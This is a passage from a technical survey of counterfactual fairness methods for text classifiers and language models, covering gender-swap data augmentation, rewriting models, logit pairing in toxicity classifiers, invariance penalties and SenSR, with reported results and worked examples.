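The more careful version did worse because of how it handled names. To avoid sentences about a "King Elizabeth", Lu and colleagues did not swap a gendered word if it referred to someone named in the text. Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019), in *It's All in the Name*, point out that this can strengthen a stereotype. If a text calls Tom a powerful executive and then says "he", the added copy is identical to the original, so "he" appears near "executive" twice in the training data. Hall Maudslay and colleagues also measured how strongly embeddings trained on news text associated male words with mathematics and female words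 with art. The association was 1.32 without treatment, 0.67 after crude swapping and 1.16 with the exception for names.

Their solution was to swap names too. They took the 2,500 most common male and female first names from American Social Security records and paired names that were similarly common and similarly exclusive to one gender. If the common name "James" always became the rare "Sybil", "Sybil" would appear almost entirely in text written about men, and the model would treat it as another male name. If "John" were paired with "Taylor", which both men and women use, many swaps would not change the gender.

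They also swapped each document with a probability of one half and kept only the resulting version, rather than duplicating the text. Duplication produces a corpus in which nearly every word occurs an even number of times, which is unlike natural language.

With both changes, the association between gender and mathematics or art disappeared in the news text but only fell from 1.64 to 1.05 in Wikipedia. Words that had leaned strongly male or female before treatment formed much less distinct clusters by gender afterward, with cluster purity down 58% in the news text and 39% in Wikipedia. The treated Wikipedia embeddings still contained much of the information about gender, since a classifier trained on them could tell which way 88.9% of these words had leaned.

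Other errors come from the word lists. *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation* (2023) shows a dictionary turning a woman's "Bachelor of Science" into a man's "Spinster of Science". *Fairness and Bias in Multimodal AI* (2024) gives the example of a man who has hot flashes because of menopause. Lu and colleagues' list pairs "manager" with "manageress". Hall Maudslay and colleagues observe that this treats "manager" as a male word, which it no longer is.

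In many languages, swapping single words produces bad grammar. The Spanish for "the German engineer is very skilled" is "el ingeniero alemán es muy experto" for a man and "la ingeniera alemana es muy experta" for a woman, so four words have to change together. Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology*, wrote a program that analyzes the grammar of a sentence, changes the gender of one noun, works out which other words most probably have to agree with it, and generates their new forms.

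The program chose the right form for about 90% of words in Spanish and 87% in Hebrew. Those results are modest, because most words need no change and a few handwritten rules already reached 86% and 84%. The program found only about 74% of the necessary gender changes in Spanish and 62% in Hebrew. It often missed the second noun in phrases like "an engineer and writer" because it could not detect that both nouns described one person.

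Even so, the copies helped reduce gender bias. Zmigrod and colleagues trained language models on Wikipedia text in four languages and compared the probabilities of masculine and feminine phrases, such as the two forms of "the good engineer". Their method reduced the difference in log-probability by a factor of 2.5 on average, ranging from 1.2 in Italian to 5.0 in Spanish. For "the good engineer" in Spanish, the difference fell from 3.7 to 2.0, while it was about 3.8 with simple word swapping. Simple swapping also made the model assign a higher probability to the ungrammatical "el ingeniera bueno" than to the correct "el ingeniero bueno".

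Gender swaps still required extensive rewriting and manual checks for the French, Spanish and German job profiles in *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring* (2026), while the English profiles often stayed nearly unchanged.

### A model that rewrites text

*Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP* (Qian, Ross and colleagues, 2022) replaced word lists with a trained model. Over five months, 524 crowdworkers produced 98,583 pairs of original and rewritten passages from books, Wikipedia and existing language data sets. They first marked words that indicate gender, race or age, then rewrote the passage for a different group. About 70% of the rewrites changed gender, and the rest were split almost equally between race and age.

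The researchers used these pairs to train a rewriter with 406 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). It takes a passage, a word in it that refers to a person, and a new attribute, and changes the references to that person to match the attribute. For example, given the word "he" and the attribute "woman", it should turn "he is Henry's favorite doctor" into "she is Henry's favorite doctor". Qian and colleagues explain that Henry's name stays because he is a different person, and that "doctor" must not become "nurse".

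The trained rewriter scored 86.7 out of 100 on a measure of overlap with human rewrites, while two rule-based programs scored 80.6 and 72.3. One of the rule-based programs changed "her friends cheek" to "him friends cheek". The trained rewriter could also handle long passages, and turned a paragraph about Queen Victoria into one about a King Victor. No such English king existed. This inaccuracy is harmless for many purposes, but the paragraph would be a poor example for training a model to detect misinformation.

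They then used the rewriter on the training text of RoBERTa, a widely used language model from 2019. In each stretch of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), they picked one word that indicated gender, race or age, chose a new attribute at random and replaced the stretch with its rewritten version, so the amount of text stayed the same. They trained two versions of the resulting model, FairBERTa, one on 16 gigabytes of text and one on 160.

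The table compares it with RoBERTa on three existing tests. HolisticBias gives the percentage of pairs of descriptions, such as two age groups, that the model treats significantly differently. The association tests give the percentage of tests that find a significant stereotype. Lower is better on both. CrowS-Pairs gives the percentage of cases in which the model scores the more stereotypical of two sentences higher, and 50 is ideal.

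| Test | RoBERTa, 16 GB | FairBERTa, 16 GB | RoBERTa, 160 GB | FairBERTa, 160 GB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gender, HolisticBias | 36.1 | 19.9 | 40.6 | 35.7 |
| Gender, CrowS-Pairs | 52.3 | 51.9 | 55.0 | 51.5 |
| Race, HolisticBias | 27.3 | 23.8 | 28.4 | 27.6 |
| Race, CrowS-Pairs | 55.0 | 55.0 | 53.9 | 57.6 |
| Age, HolisticBias | 42.9 | 38.9 | 36.4 | 41.7 |
| Age, CrowS-Pairs | 50.6 | 63.2 | 66.7 | 63.2 |
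| Association tests | 53.5 | 40.0 | 60.0 | 36.7 |

Gender bias fell in every comparison, though on HolisticBias the reduction was much smaller with more training text. The results for race and age were mixed, and some got worse. One reason may be that the rewriter had seen far fewer examples of these changes. Qian and colleagues also suspect that it struggles with the many ways of expressing age, such as a year of birth. FairBERTa's average score on six standard language tasks was slightly higher at both sizes.

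### Fine-tuning on rewritten examples

Developers usually adapt a model like RoBERTa to a particular task by fine-tuning it, or training it further on labeled examples. Qian and colleagues therefore also tried rewriting those examples while keeping their labels. To measure the effect, they rewrote the test examples that mention gender, race or age and calculated the percentage of the model's answers that changed. They call this flip rate the fairscore, but a lower score is better.

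For the models trained on 160 gigabytes, the average flip rates over five tasks were:

| Model | Original fine-tuning data | Rewritten fine-tuning data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RoBERTa | 4.66% | 3.23% |
| FairBERTa | 3.57% | 3.19% |

Rewriting the fine-tuning data alone produced almost all of the improvement. Also rewriting the 160 gigabytes of earlier training text, which takes far more computing, lowered the flip rate by only another 0.04 points. It helped the smaller models more, lowering their rate from 4.08% to 3.39%. Fine-tuning on rewritten data lowered average task performance by about half a point or less for the larger models and by just under one point for the smaller ones.

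The improvement did not extend to every task. On the smallest data set, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, the larger RoBERTa's flip rate rose from 4.03% to 6.45%.

These flip rates measure fairness less broadly than the name "fairscore" suggests. The same rewriter produced both the training examples and the test pairs, so a model may have adapted to this rewriter's patterns without becoming equally stable under other changes. The researchers also did not compare the rewrites with neutral paraphrases, so some of the original flips may have occurred with any change in wording.

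Keeping the original label on a swapped copy can also be a mistake. Some definitions of hate speech cover only minoritized groups, so a hateful sentence about women no longer counts as hate speech when it is changed to be about men, a case called an asymmetric counterfactual. Qian and colleagues advise caution with hate speech for this reason, and cite a 2022 study in which training on counterfactual examples made a classifier more likely to flag harmless mentions of identity groups.

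### Swaps in images

Generative models can make comparable changes to pictures. *Gender Slopes* (Joo and Kärkkäinen, 2020) altered the apparent gender or race of faces to test computer vision models for counterfactual fairness. Isolating the attribute is harder in pictures than in text, because no single part of a face marks gender the way a pronoun does. A generative model learns from photographs what makes a face look female, and if the women in them smile more or wear more makeup than the men, it may also add a smile or makeup. If a smile detector then gives the altered face a higher score, the score may reflect the added smile rather than bias.

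### Augmentation since 2025

Augmentation is still in use. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) lists it as a primary way to reduce bias through a language model's training data. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) uses it as a baseline in experiments on models including Llama-3-8B, but with ready-made sentences that contradict stereotypes instead of swapped copies.

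Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, tested word swapping on five models. Earlier studies had found that fine-tuning on swapped sentences tends to make a model worse at language in general. Parihar and colleagues suspected that the swapped sentences were too unlike the text the model first learned from. To fix this, they swapped the gendered words and then had a larger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, rephrase each sentence with more context. They dropped the sentences whose meaning the smaller model was least certain about, for example the worst 30%, and fine-tuned the smaller model on the rest.

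They report less gender bias than with plain swapping, and no loss of language ability. But the newest of their five models, Llama-3.2-1B, has only about a billion parameters, and the others include BERT (2018) and GPT-2 (2019), so the result is weak evidence about the much larger models behind the chatbots of 2026.

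## Penalizing changed outputs in toxicity classifiers, 2018 to 2021

A toxicity classifier scores how likely a comment is to drive people out of an online discussion. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, trained one that gave "Some people are gay" a score of 0.98 and "Some people are straight" a score of 0.02, although neither sentence is an insult. Adding copies of comments with the identity words swapped to the training data only lowered the first score to 0.82. A training penalty that grows when changing the identity word changes the classifier's output worked better.

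### How a harmless word came to look toxic

The classifier was trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages that human raters had labeled toxic or non-toxic. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) reports that, in a similar collection, the word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. About 9.6% of the comments in the paper's test set were toxic. If that rate holds for the whole collection, roughly 58% of the comments containing "gay" were toxic. A classifier that treats the word as evidence of toxicity would then be right more often than not, and its training data would contain few harmless uses to correct the association.

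Dixon and colleagues point out that the harm this does depends on how a site uses the scores. A site that deletes high-scoring comments would suppress discussion of gay people. If moderators instead review them first, harmless comments about gay people might appear sooner than other comments.

Dixon and colleagues tried to fix the imbalance by adding 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles, which almost never use identity terms maliciously. For each of the worst-affected terms, they added enough passages to bring its share of toxic examples down to the usual level. They did this separately for short and long comments because toxic comments tend to be short. The classifier's false positive rate then varied 29% less between identity terms, though most of the variation remained. Adding the same number of random passages slightly increased the variation, so the balance mattered, not just the amount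 of data.

### Counterfactual token fairness

Garg and colleagues wanted a requirement that applies to each comment. Starting from a list of 50 identity terms, they write $\Phi(x)$ for all the versions of a comment $x$ that result from exchanging one term for another. A classifier $f$ satisfies counterfactual token fairness, within a tolerance $\epsilon$, if

$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every comment } x \text{ and every } x' \in \Phi(x)$$

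A "token" here is a word. The definition is much narrower than the counterfactual fairness of Kusner and colleagues, since it leaves out anything else that would differ if a person belonged to another group.

The absolute counterfactual gap measures how far a classifier falls short. It is the change in score averaged over all the swaps for one comment, then over all comments that contain a listed term. The evaluation only used comments of at most ten words, where a swap is more likely to make sense.

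They compared three treatments. The first, blindness, replaces every listed term with the same placeholder, so the classifier can tell that a comment mentions an identity but not which one. The gap on listed terms is then zero by construction. The second is augmentation. The third, counterfactual logit pairing, adds a penalty to the quantity that training minimizes:

$$\sum_{x} J(f(x), y) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{x} \mathbb{E}_{x' \in \Phi(x)}\, |g(x) - g(x')|$$

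Here $J$ is the ordinary loss, which is large when the score disagrees with the label $y$. The second sum is the average difference in the logit $g$ between a comment and its swapped versions. The logit is the logarithm of the odds, $\ln\frac{f}{1-f}$. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. To save computing time, Garg and colleagues picked one random swap per comment during training instead of averaging over all of them. They took the idea for the penalty from work on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to fool a classifier.

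Suppose "Some people are straight" is in the training data with the label "non-toxic". The calculation for this sentence and its swapped version goes as follows:

1. The baseline gives the sentence 0.02. Its ordinary loss is $-\ln(0.98) \approx 0.02$, so ordinary training finds almost nothing to correct.
2. The logits of the two versions are $\ln(0.02/0.98) \approx -3.89$ and $\ln(0.98/0.02) \approx 3.89$, which differ by 7.78.
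3. With $\lambda = 5$, the strongest setting, the penalty is $5 \times 7.78 = 38.9$, and the total loss is about 38.9.
4. After training with this penalty, the classifier gave both versions 0.14. The penalty is now zero and the ordinary loss is $-\ln(0.86) \approx 0.15$.

The classifier became slightly less accurate on the "straight" sentence (0.13 in ordinary loss) but far more consistent. The penalty doesn't use the swapped version's label, so it can also work on unlabeled comments.

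### Large gains on listed words, small gains on others

Garg and colleagues trained each classifier ten times on data from 160,000 Wikipedia comments and averaged the results. They used 35 of the identity terms in training and held out 12. They measured the gaps on comments from a different internet forum, where identity terms are more common, and on synthetic sentences built from templates. The first three columns of numbers give the counterfactual gap on non-toxic text. The last two give the average difference between identity terms in the share of toxic comments the classifier catches and in the share of non-toxic comments it clears.

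| Training | Trained terms | Held-out terms | Synthetic, trained terms | Catching toxic | Clearing non-toxic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 0.140 | 0.091 | 0.180 | 0.082 | 0.084 |
| Blindness | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.000 | 0.114 | 0.039 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.087 | 0.226 | 0.083 | 0.065 |
| Pairing, λ = 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.078 | 0.082 | 0.078 | 0.058 |
| Pairing, λ = 1 | 0.007 | 0.084 | 0.015 | 0.104 | 0.039 |
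| Pairing, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.004 | 0.112 | 0.041 |

The strongest penalty removed about 99% of the gap on the terms used in training but only about 16% on the held-out ones. Garg and colleagues conclude that pairing generalizes better than blindness, and it does, but only slightly. A penalty a hundred times weaker did almost as well on held-out terms, and one between the two did worse than either, so strengthening the penalty does not seem to be a good way to protect words that the developer forgot to list.

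The classifier's embeddings suggest why. The average cosine similarity between identity terms (1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction, 0 that they are unrelated) was 0.25 in the baseline and 0.87 under the strongest penalty. With that penalty, the classifier had learned to treat these words almost as synonyms, which is close to blindness, but nothing in the penalty moves the embedding of an unlisted word toward theirs.

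Blindness and pairing bring scores together at different levels. The blind classifier gave 0.61 to all four sentences of the form "Some people are ..." that used a trained term. With a cutoff of 0.5, it would flag "Some people are Jewish" and "Some people are Muslim", which the baseline scored below the cutoff, at 0.28 and 0.46. Its counterfactual gap is zero because it makes the same error for every group. Pairing lowered the scores for these sentences to 0.13 or 0.14.

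Augmentation reduced the gap on forum comments only slightly, from 0.140 to 0.127, and increased it on synthetic non-toxic sentences from 0.180 to 0.226. It had worked much better for Zhao and colleagues with pronouns and occupations.

None of the treatments made the classifier noticeably worse overall. AUC, the chance that a random toxic comment gets a higher score than a random non-toxic one, stayed between 0.962 and 0.964. This is a weak check because most Wikipedia comments contain no identity term, and the treatments would barely affect them. Among comments with an identity term, the classifiers with small counterfactual gaps correctly classified more of the non-toxic comments but missed more of the toxic ones.

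The strongest penalty also increased the difference between identity terms in how often the classifier caught toxic comments, from 0.082 to 0.112, but halved the difference in how often it cleared non-toxic ones. Equalized odds requires both differences to be small, so the result was mixed by that standard. The weakest penalty looks like the best compromise, since it halved the counterfactual gap on the identity terms used in training and slightly reduced both differences.

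### When the two versions deserve different scores

Some of the missed comments are toxic because of the identity word. "That's so gay" is a common insult on internet forums, but "That's so straight" is not. Such a pair is called an asymmetric counterfactual. A classifier that must give both sentences the same score will either miss the insult, which harms the group the training was supposed to protect, or flag the harmless sentence.

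To see how often this happened, Garg and colleagues looked at the toxic comments in the test set that contain identity terms. The classifier with the strongest penalty misclassified 83 that the baseline had classified correctly, and one of the researchers judged that 27 of these had an asymmetric counterfactual. It also correctly classified 20 that the baseline had missed, none of which had an asymmetric counterfactual. Asymmetry therefore accounts for about a third of the new errors. A possible explanation for the other 56 is that the baseline had classified some of them correctly only because it treated the identity term as a sign of toxicity.

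Garg and colleagues had expected the problem and tried applying the penalty only to comments labeled non-toxic. Most swaps leave a harmless comment harmless, but if a comment's only toxic element is an attack on a vulnerable group, most swaps will remove the attack, so the two versions should not get the same score. The rule sounds reasonable, though there are exceptions, such as a harmless comment about "black power" that becomes one about "white power".

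Restricting the penalty to harmless comments did little to preserve the gap on toxic comments, where some gap is appropriate. The baseline's gap on toxic comments was 0.241. The restricted penalty reduced it to 0.029, and the same penalty on all comments reduced it to 0.010. The classifier uses the same embedding for a word in every comment, so once training on harmless comments has made "gay" and "straight" nearly interchangeable, they are nearly interchangeable in insults too. With the restricted penalty at full strength, the average similarity between identity terms was 0.81, almost as high as with the unrestricted penalty.

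### Choosing which swaps to penalize

Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection*, tried filtering the swaps instead of the comments. They used the language model GPT-2 to estimate each sentence's probability, and penalized the classifier for changing its output after a swap only if the new sentence was at least as probable as the original. Changing "Muslim" to another group in a sentence about terrorism usually makes the sentence less probable, because GPT-2 has learned the stereotype. The filter drops such swaps, so the classifier can score the two versions differently without a penalty.

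They fine-tuned the language model BERT on posts from Gab and Stormfront, two sites with a lot of hate speech. The table gives the F1 score for detecting hate and the counterfactual gap in logits on simple sentences such as "You are a [adjective] [group]", where changing the group should make no difference.

| Penalty | Gab: F1 | Gab: gap | Stormfront: F1 | Stormfront: gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
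| None | 73.3 | 1.99 | 78.5 | 1.16 |
| Non-hateful posts only | 70.0 | 1.98 | 77.6 | 0.98 |
| Filtered swaps | 73.3 | 0.87 | 82.0 | 0.53 |

The filtered penalty did clearly better on both measures than the rule that Garg and colleagues tried, but there is weaker evidence that it did so by recognizing asymmetric pairs. When the researchers chose which of two swaps better preserved a sentence's hatefulness and likelihood, they agreed with the filter only 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They also tested the classifiers on stereotyped sentences and counted a smaller gap in scores as fairer, although they argue that such sentences may deserve different scores. The filter also leaves out harmless sentences that happen to fit a stereotype, so those sentences get no protection.

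Single-word swaps also produce odd sentences. *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification* (Lohia, 2022) gives the example of a statue of Christ standing in a temple and proposes changing all related words together.

Google released logit pairing in 2023 as part of a free software toolkit. *Counterfactual Logit Pairing* (Radharapu, 2023) describes a demonstration in which deleting words such as "gay" or "mother" changed the classification of about 13% of comments with female terms and 14% of those with male terms. Training with the penalty reduced these rates to about 1.3% and 1.4%. The model was tested on the same kind of deletion it was trained on, so these figures are comparable to the 2018 result for trained terms, not the one for held-out terms. The developers handled asymmetry by manually leaving slurs off the word list, because a comment should score differently without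 them.

This is not enough when the same slur can be an insult or a sign of affection. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight AI systems on 300 posts containing slurs for Black people, gay men or women. Members of each community had judged whether the word was derogatory or reclaimed (used with pride or familiarity by people it once insulted). The systems' agreement with the majority judgment ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They did worst on the slur for Black people.

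Several of these systems follow a policy written in ordinary language, so a developer can add that reclaimed slurs are allowed. When Chance and Chang did this with Google's ShieldGemma, its estimated probability of a violation fell by 0.13 on average for reclaimed uses, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. The system flagged fewer harmless posts mainly because it became more lenient toward both kinds of use. These systems date from around 2024, so the newest models may do better.

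Such systems are replacing Perspective API, Google's widely used toxicity classifier, which scored "I am a lesbian" at 0.51 and "I am a man" at 0.2. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective shuts down on December 31, 2026.

### A penalty that needs no matched pairs

All these methods need someone to produce sensible swaps. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021), Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues developed penalties that need only ordinary examples with a known sensitive attribute. If a classifier's output never changes with the attribute, its scores must show a certain statistical pattern, so the penalties train the classifier to show that pattern. The pattern depends on whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text.

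$X$ is the text, $Y$ is the label and $A$ is the attribute. Online product reviews can illustrate both cases, with the reviewer's gender as $A$.

In one case the label causes the text. A customer first decides on a star rating and then writes a review to match, and the classifier has to recover the rating. Suppose the women in the data gave higher ratings than the men. A classifier that ignores every trace of gender will still predict higher ratings for women on average, and correctly so. But among reviews with the same rating, its scores should have the same distribution for both:

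$$P(f(X) \mid A = 0,\, Y = y) = P(f(X) \mid A = 1,\, Y = y)$$

This is equalized odds. The matching penalty, called conditional, measures how far apart the two distributions are for each rating.

In the other case the text causes the label. Readers see a review and vote on whether it was helpful, and the classifier has to predict the votes. Suppose men and women write equally informative reviews, but women more often review popular products, which attract more votes. A classifier that scores only how informative a review is should then have the same distribution of scores for both:

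$$P(f(X) \mid A = 0) = P(f(X) \mid A = 1)$$

This is demographic parity, and the matching penalty is called marginal. The conditional penalty would be a mistake here. Among reviews with many votes, those by men got less help from the product's popularity, so they tend to be more informative. The classifier should score them higher, but the conditional penalty would push it to stop using the feature that matters. In the first case, the marginal penalty would likewise penalize a classifier for correctly predicting that women gave higher ratings.

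Veitch and colleagues tested both penalties on Amazon reviews and on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from the other. They then perturbed the texts to see whether the predictions changed. The matching penalty made predictions more stable than the wrong one did, and the wrong one could even make a model more sensitive to the perturbation than having no penalty.

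An invariant model must show the pattern, but a model that isn't invariant can show it too. The lender described earlier, with green and purple applicants, satisfied both demographic parity and equalized odds, yet changing an applicant's color reversed every decision. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (2023) derives the same patterns from weaker assumptions, but it also shows only that invariance implies the pattern, not the reverse. A developer who uses such a penalty therefore still needs some matched pairs to check whether the model is invariant.

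It is also hard to say which case applies to toxic comments. Raters label a comment after reading it, so the text causes the label, which is a reason to use the marginal penalty. But people who want to insult someone also choose whom to insult, so the intent to insult affects the text. If comments about gay people are insulting more often than other comments on some forum, the marginal penalty would penalize a classifier for correctly detecting the insults.

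### When the population changes

The share of comments about a group that are toxic varies between forums, so a classifier that relies on the group's name may fail when it is used on a different forum. In *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning*, Adragna, Madras and colleagues (2020) tested a method that uses this variation. Their data were comments from news sites, where about 28% of comments about Black people were toxic, compared with 11% of all comments.

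They exaggerated the correlation to create two training populations, one in which 80% of the comments about the group were toxic and one in which 90% were. In the test population they reversed the correlation, so that only 10% of the comments about the group were toxic. Half of all comments in each population were toxic and half were about the group, so a classifier that relied only on whether a comment was about the group would be right 80% or 90% of the time in training and 10% of the time in the test.

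The method, invariant risk minimization, looks for features that predict the label equally well in every training population. Let $\Phi(x)$ now stand for the logit that the classifier gives a comment, and $R^e$ for its average loss in population $e$. The version that Adragna and colleagues used minimizes

$$\sum_{e} \left( R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left\| \nabla_{w}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big|_{w=1} \right\|^2 \right)$$

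The number $w$ multiplies every logit and always equals 1. The penalty is positive if a slightly larger or smaller $w$ would reduce the loss in that population. Suppose a classifier's only input is whether a comment is about the group. For comments that are, the ideal logit is $\ln(80/20) \approx 1.39$ in the first population and $\ln(90/10) \approx 2.20$ in the second. No single logit is ideal in both, so changing $w$ would reduce the loss in at least one population, and the penalty is positive. A feature with the same relationship to toxicity in both populations adds no penalty.

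Adragna and colleagues repeated the experiment for four identities. The equalized-odds gap is the average difference in error rates between comments about the given identity and other comments, measured on the test population.

| Comments about | Accuracy in training populations: ordinary / invariant | Accuracy in test population: ordinary / invariant | Equalized-odds gap: ordinary / invariant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
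| Black people | 85.3% / 80.6% | 48.2% / 58.1% | 49.6 / 29.8 |
| Muslims | 84.7% / 81.1% | 48.6% / 57.0% | 48.8 / 32.5 |
| LGBTQ people | 84.4% / 78.7% | 55.7% / 60.5% | 38.2 / 23.6 |
| Neurodiverse people | 83.0% / 80.3% | 63.0% / 62.5% | 26.9 / 25.0 |

For the first three groups, the invariant classifier was more accurate on the test population and considerably fairer, but about 4 to 6 points less accurate on the training populations. Comments about neurodiverse people showed no such benefit, and the ordinary classifier had also lost the least accuracy on them.

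The gains are still modest. Adragna and colleagues estimate that a classifier free of the correlation would reach about 80% on the test population, and even the best of these results is far below that. They also chose the training settings partly by accuracy on the test population, which a developer could not do for an unknown forum. And the test compares populations rather than matched pairs, so it doesn't show whether changing the group mentioned in a comment would change its score.

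To check that the invariant classifier relied less on identity, the researchers added a marker showing whether each comment was about the group. For comments about Black people, test accuracy then fell from 48.2% to 38.8% for the ordinary classifier, but only from 58.1% to 56.0% for the invariant one.

The invariant classifier apparently relied on the length of the comment instead. When the researchers represented each comment by the sum of its word embeddings, which tends to grow with length, the classifier averaged 62.3% on the test population. When they used the mean, which removes the information about length, it fell to 50%, no better than chance. Short comments were more often toxic in all the populations, so length qualified as an invariant feature even though it does not make a comment toxic. Length would probably be much less useful on Twitter, where every post is short.

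## Training against the worst perturbation, 2019 to 2021

Logit pairing compares each comment with swaps picked at random from a list, and it did little to reduce bias involving words outside the list. *Training Individually Fair ML Models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness* (Yurochkin, Bower and Sun, 2019) introduced a method called Sensitive Subspace Robustness, or SenSR. Instead of using a list, SenSR searches for the change to each training example's sensitive attribute that makes the model perform worst, then trains the model on the changed example.

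The SenSR paper compares the search for the worst perturbation to the work of an auditor who edits résumés to find changes that should make no difference but cause the model to make errors. Automating this search requires a rule for which changes should make no difference. The individual fairness condition of Dwork and colleagues expresses that rule as a distance between people, so SenSR starts by constructing that distance.

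### A distance that ignores some differences

SenSR treats an input, such as a word embedding or a row of census data, as a list of numbers that defines a point in a high-dimensional space. Some directions in this space reflect the sensitive attribute. An expert can supply them, for example by naming words that a model should treat alike. If the data record the attribute, the weights of a simple model trained to predict it from the other features give a direction. Otherwise, one can take a group of inputs that should be treated alike, such as first names, and calculate the main directions in which they differ.

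Let $S$ be the matrix that keeps only the part of a difference that lies along the sensitive directions. Then $\Sigma = I - S$ keeps everything else, and the squared distance between two inputs is

$$d(x, x')^2 = (x - x')^\top\, \Sigma\, (x - x')$$

Two inputs that differ only along the sensitive directions are at distance zero. Any other difference counts in full toward the distance. Yurochkin and colleagues call inputs that are close by this measure "comparable", because they may still differ a great deal in gender or race.

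### Searching within a budget

SenSR is a form of distributionally robust optimization, which trains a model to do well on the worst data set within some range of the real one. Here the range contains every data set made by moving the training examples, with their labels unchanged, as long as the average squared distance moved is at most a budget $\epsilon$. Movement along the sensitive directions does not count toward the budget.

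Write $P_n$ for the training data, $Q$ for an altered population, $W(Q, P_n)$ for the smallest average squared distance that turns one into the other, and $\ell$ for the loss of a model with weights $\theta$. SenSR solves

$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{Q:\, W(Q, P_n) \le \epsilon}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim Q}\left[\ell(x, y; \theta)\right]$$

The maximum ranges over whole populations, far too many to try. A known duality result replaces it with a separate search for each training example:

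$$\min_{\theta}\; \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \left\{ \lambda\epsilon + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{x}\left[\ell(x, y_i; \theta) - \lambda\, d(x, x_i)^2\right] \right\}$$

The number $\lambda$ now acts as a price on distance. A distant input is worth choosing only if it raises the loss by more than the price of getting there. The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Draw a small batch of training examples.
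2. Starting from each example $x_i$, move step by step toward an input $x_i^*$ with a higher value of $\ell - \lambda d^2$. In practice, the program first moves along the sensitive directions, then makes small moves in all directions if the budget is above zero.
3. Raise the price $\lambda$ if the average squared distance moved exceeds $\epsilon$, and lower it (but not below zero) if the average is under $\epsilon$.
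4. Adjust the model's weights to reduce the loss at the new inputs $x_i^*$, using the original labels $y_i$.

### An example with two features

Take a hiring model with two features. One is a candidate's qualification, $q$. The other, $a$, runs from −3 to 3 and summarizes the gender cues in the application. The sensitive direction is the $a$ axis, so the squared distance between two candidates is just $(q - q')^2$. The model's score is

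$$s = w_q\, q + w_a\, a$$

The label $y$ is 1 for a suitable candidate and −1 for an unsuitable one, and the loss is $\ln(1 + e^{-ys})$. For simplicity, the budget is zero, so only $a$ can change.

Suppose the weights are $w_q = 1$ and $w_a = 0.5$, and a suitable candidate has $q = 2$ and $a = 1$. The score is 2.5 and the loss is 0.08. The search moves $a$ to −3 without penalty, which lowers the score to 0.5 and raises the loss to 0.47. A training step of size 0.1 at this new point reduces $w_a$ from 0.5 to 0.39 and increases $w_q$ from 1 to 1.08. The same step at the original point would have increased $w_a$ slightly, to 0.51, because this candidate's gender cues happened to agree with the right answer.

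For any candidate, the search picks whichever end of the $a$ axis is worse, so the loss after the search is

$$\ln\left(1 + e^{-y\, w_q q\, +\, 3|w_a|}\right)$$

This grows with $|w_a|$, so the best choice is $w_a = 0$. If $a$ were unbounded, the search could make the loss arbitrarily large for any nonzero $w_a$.

### Names and sentiment

Yurochkin and colleagues first tried SenSR on a small neural network that classifies words as positive ("smart") or negative ("anxiety"). The network had learned only from such words, but people might use it on reviews or news articles that contain names, which should not affect the result. They tested it on 94 first names, 49 typical of white Americans and 45 typical of African Americans.

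They measured the difference between groups in the average log-odds of "positive". The ordinary network had a race gap of 7.01, so the odds of "positive" were about 1,100 times as high for a typical white name as for a typical Black one. To check something other than names, they also compared "Let's go get Italian food" with "Let's go get Mexican food".

| Training | Accuracy | Race gap | Gender gap | Cuisine gap |
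| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 95% | 7.01 | 5.59 | 4.10 |
| Gender direction removed from embeddings | 94% | 6.85 | 4.33 | 3.44 |
| Worst case, ordinary distance | 94% | 3.88 | 1.42 | 1.33 |
| Sensitive directions projected out | 94% | 1.00 | 1.99 | 1.70 |
| SenSR, broad list of names | 94% | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| SenSR, the 94 test names | 93% | 0.11 | 0.04 | 1.11 |

SenSR reduced the race gap to 0.30, which means the odds for white names were only about 1.35 times as high. It took its 50 sensitive directions from a list of 11,000 baby names registered in New York City. Only 32 names on that list were also test names, so most of the improvement carried over to names the method had not seen. Worst-case training with the ordinary straight-line distance left a race gap of 3.88, so the choice of distance mattered.

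In the last row of the table, the researchers used the 94 test names as the sensitive directions. The race gap fell further, to 0.11, but the cuisine gap was 1.11, almost five times as large as with the broad list. They call this "fairness over-fitting". It probably happens because the 94 directions describe those particular names, including quirks that no other word shares, while the 50 directions summarize how thousands of names differ. Some of these broad patterns, such as ethnic associations, probably also separate "Italian" from "Mexican".

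The cuisine check uses only one pair of sentences, so it is weak evidence about anything beyond names. The overfitted version also did slightly better on it than the methods other than SenSR. Still, a developer who had tested only on the 94 names would have picked the version that generalized worse.

### Predicting income

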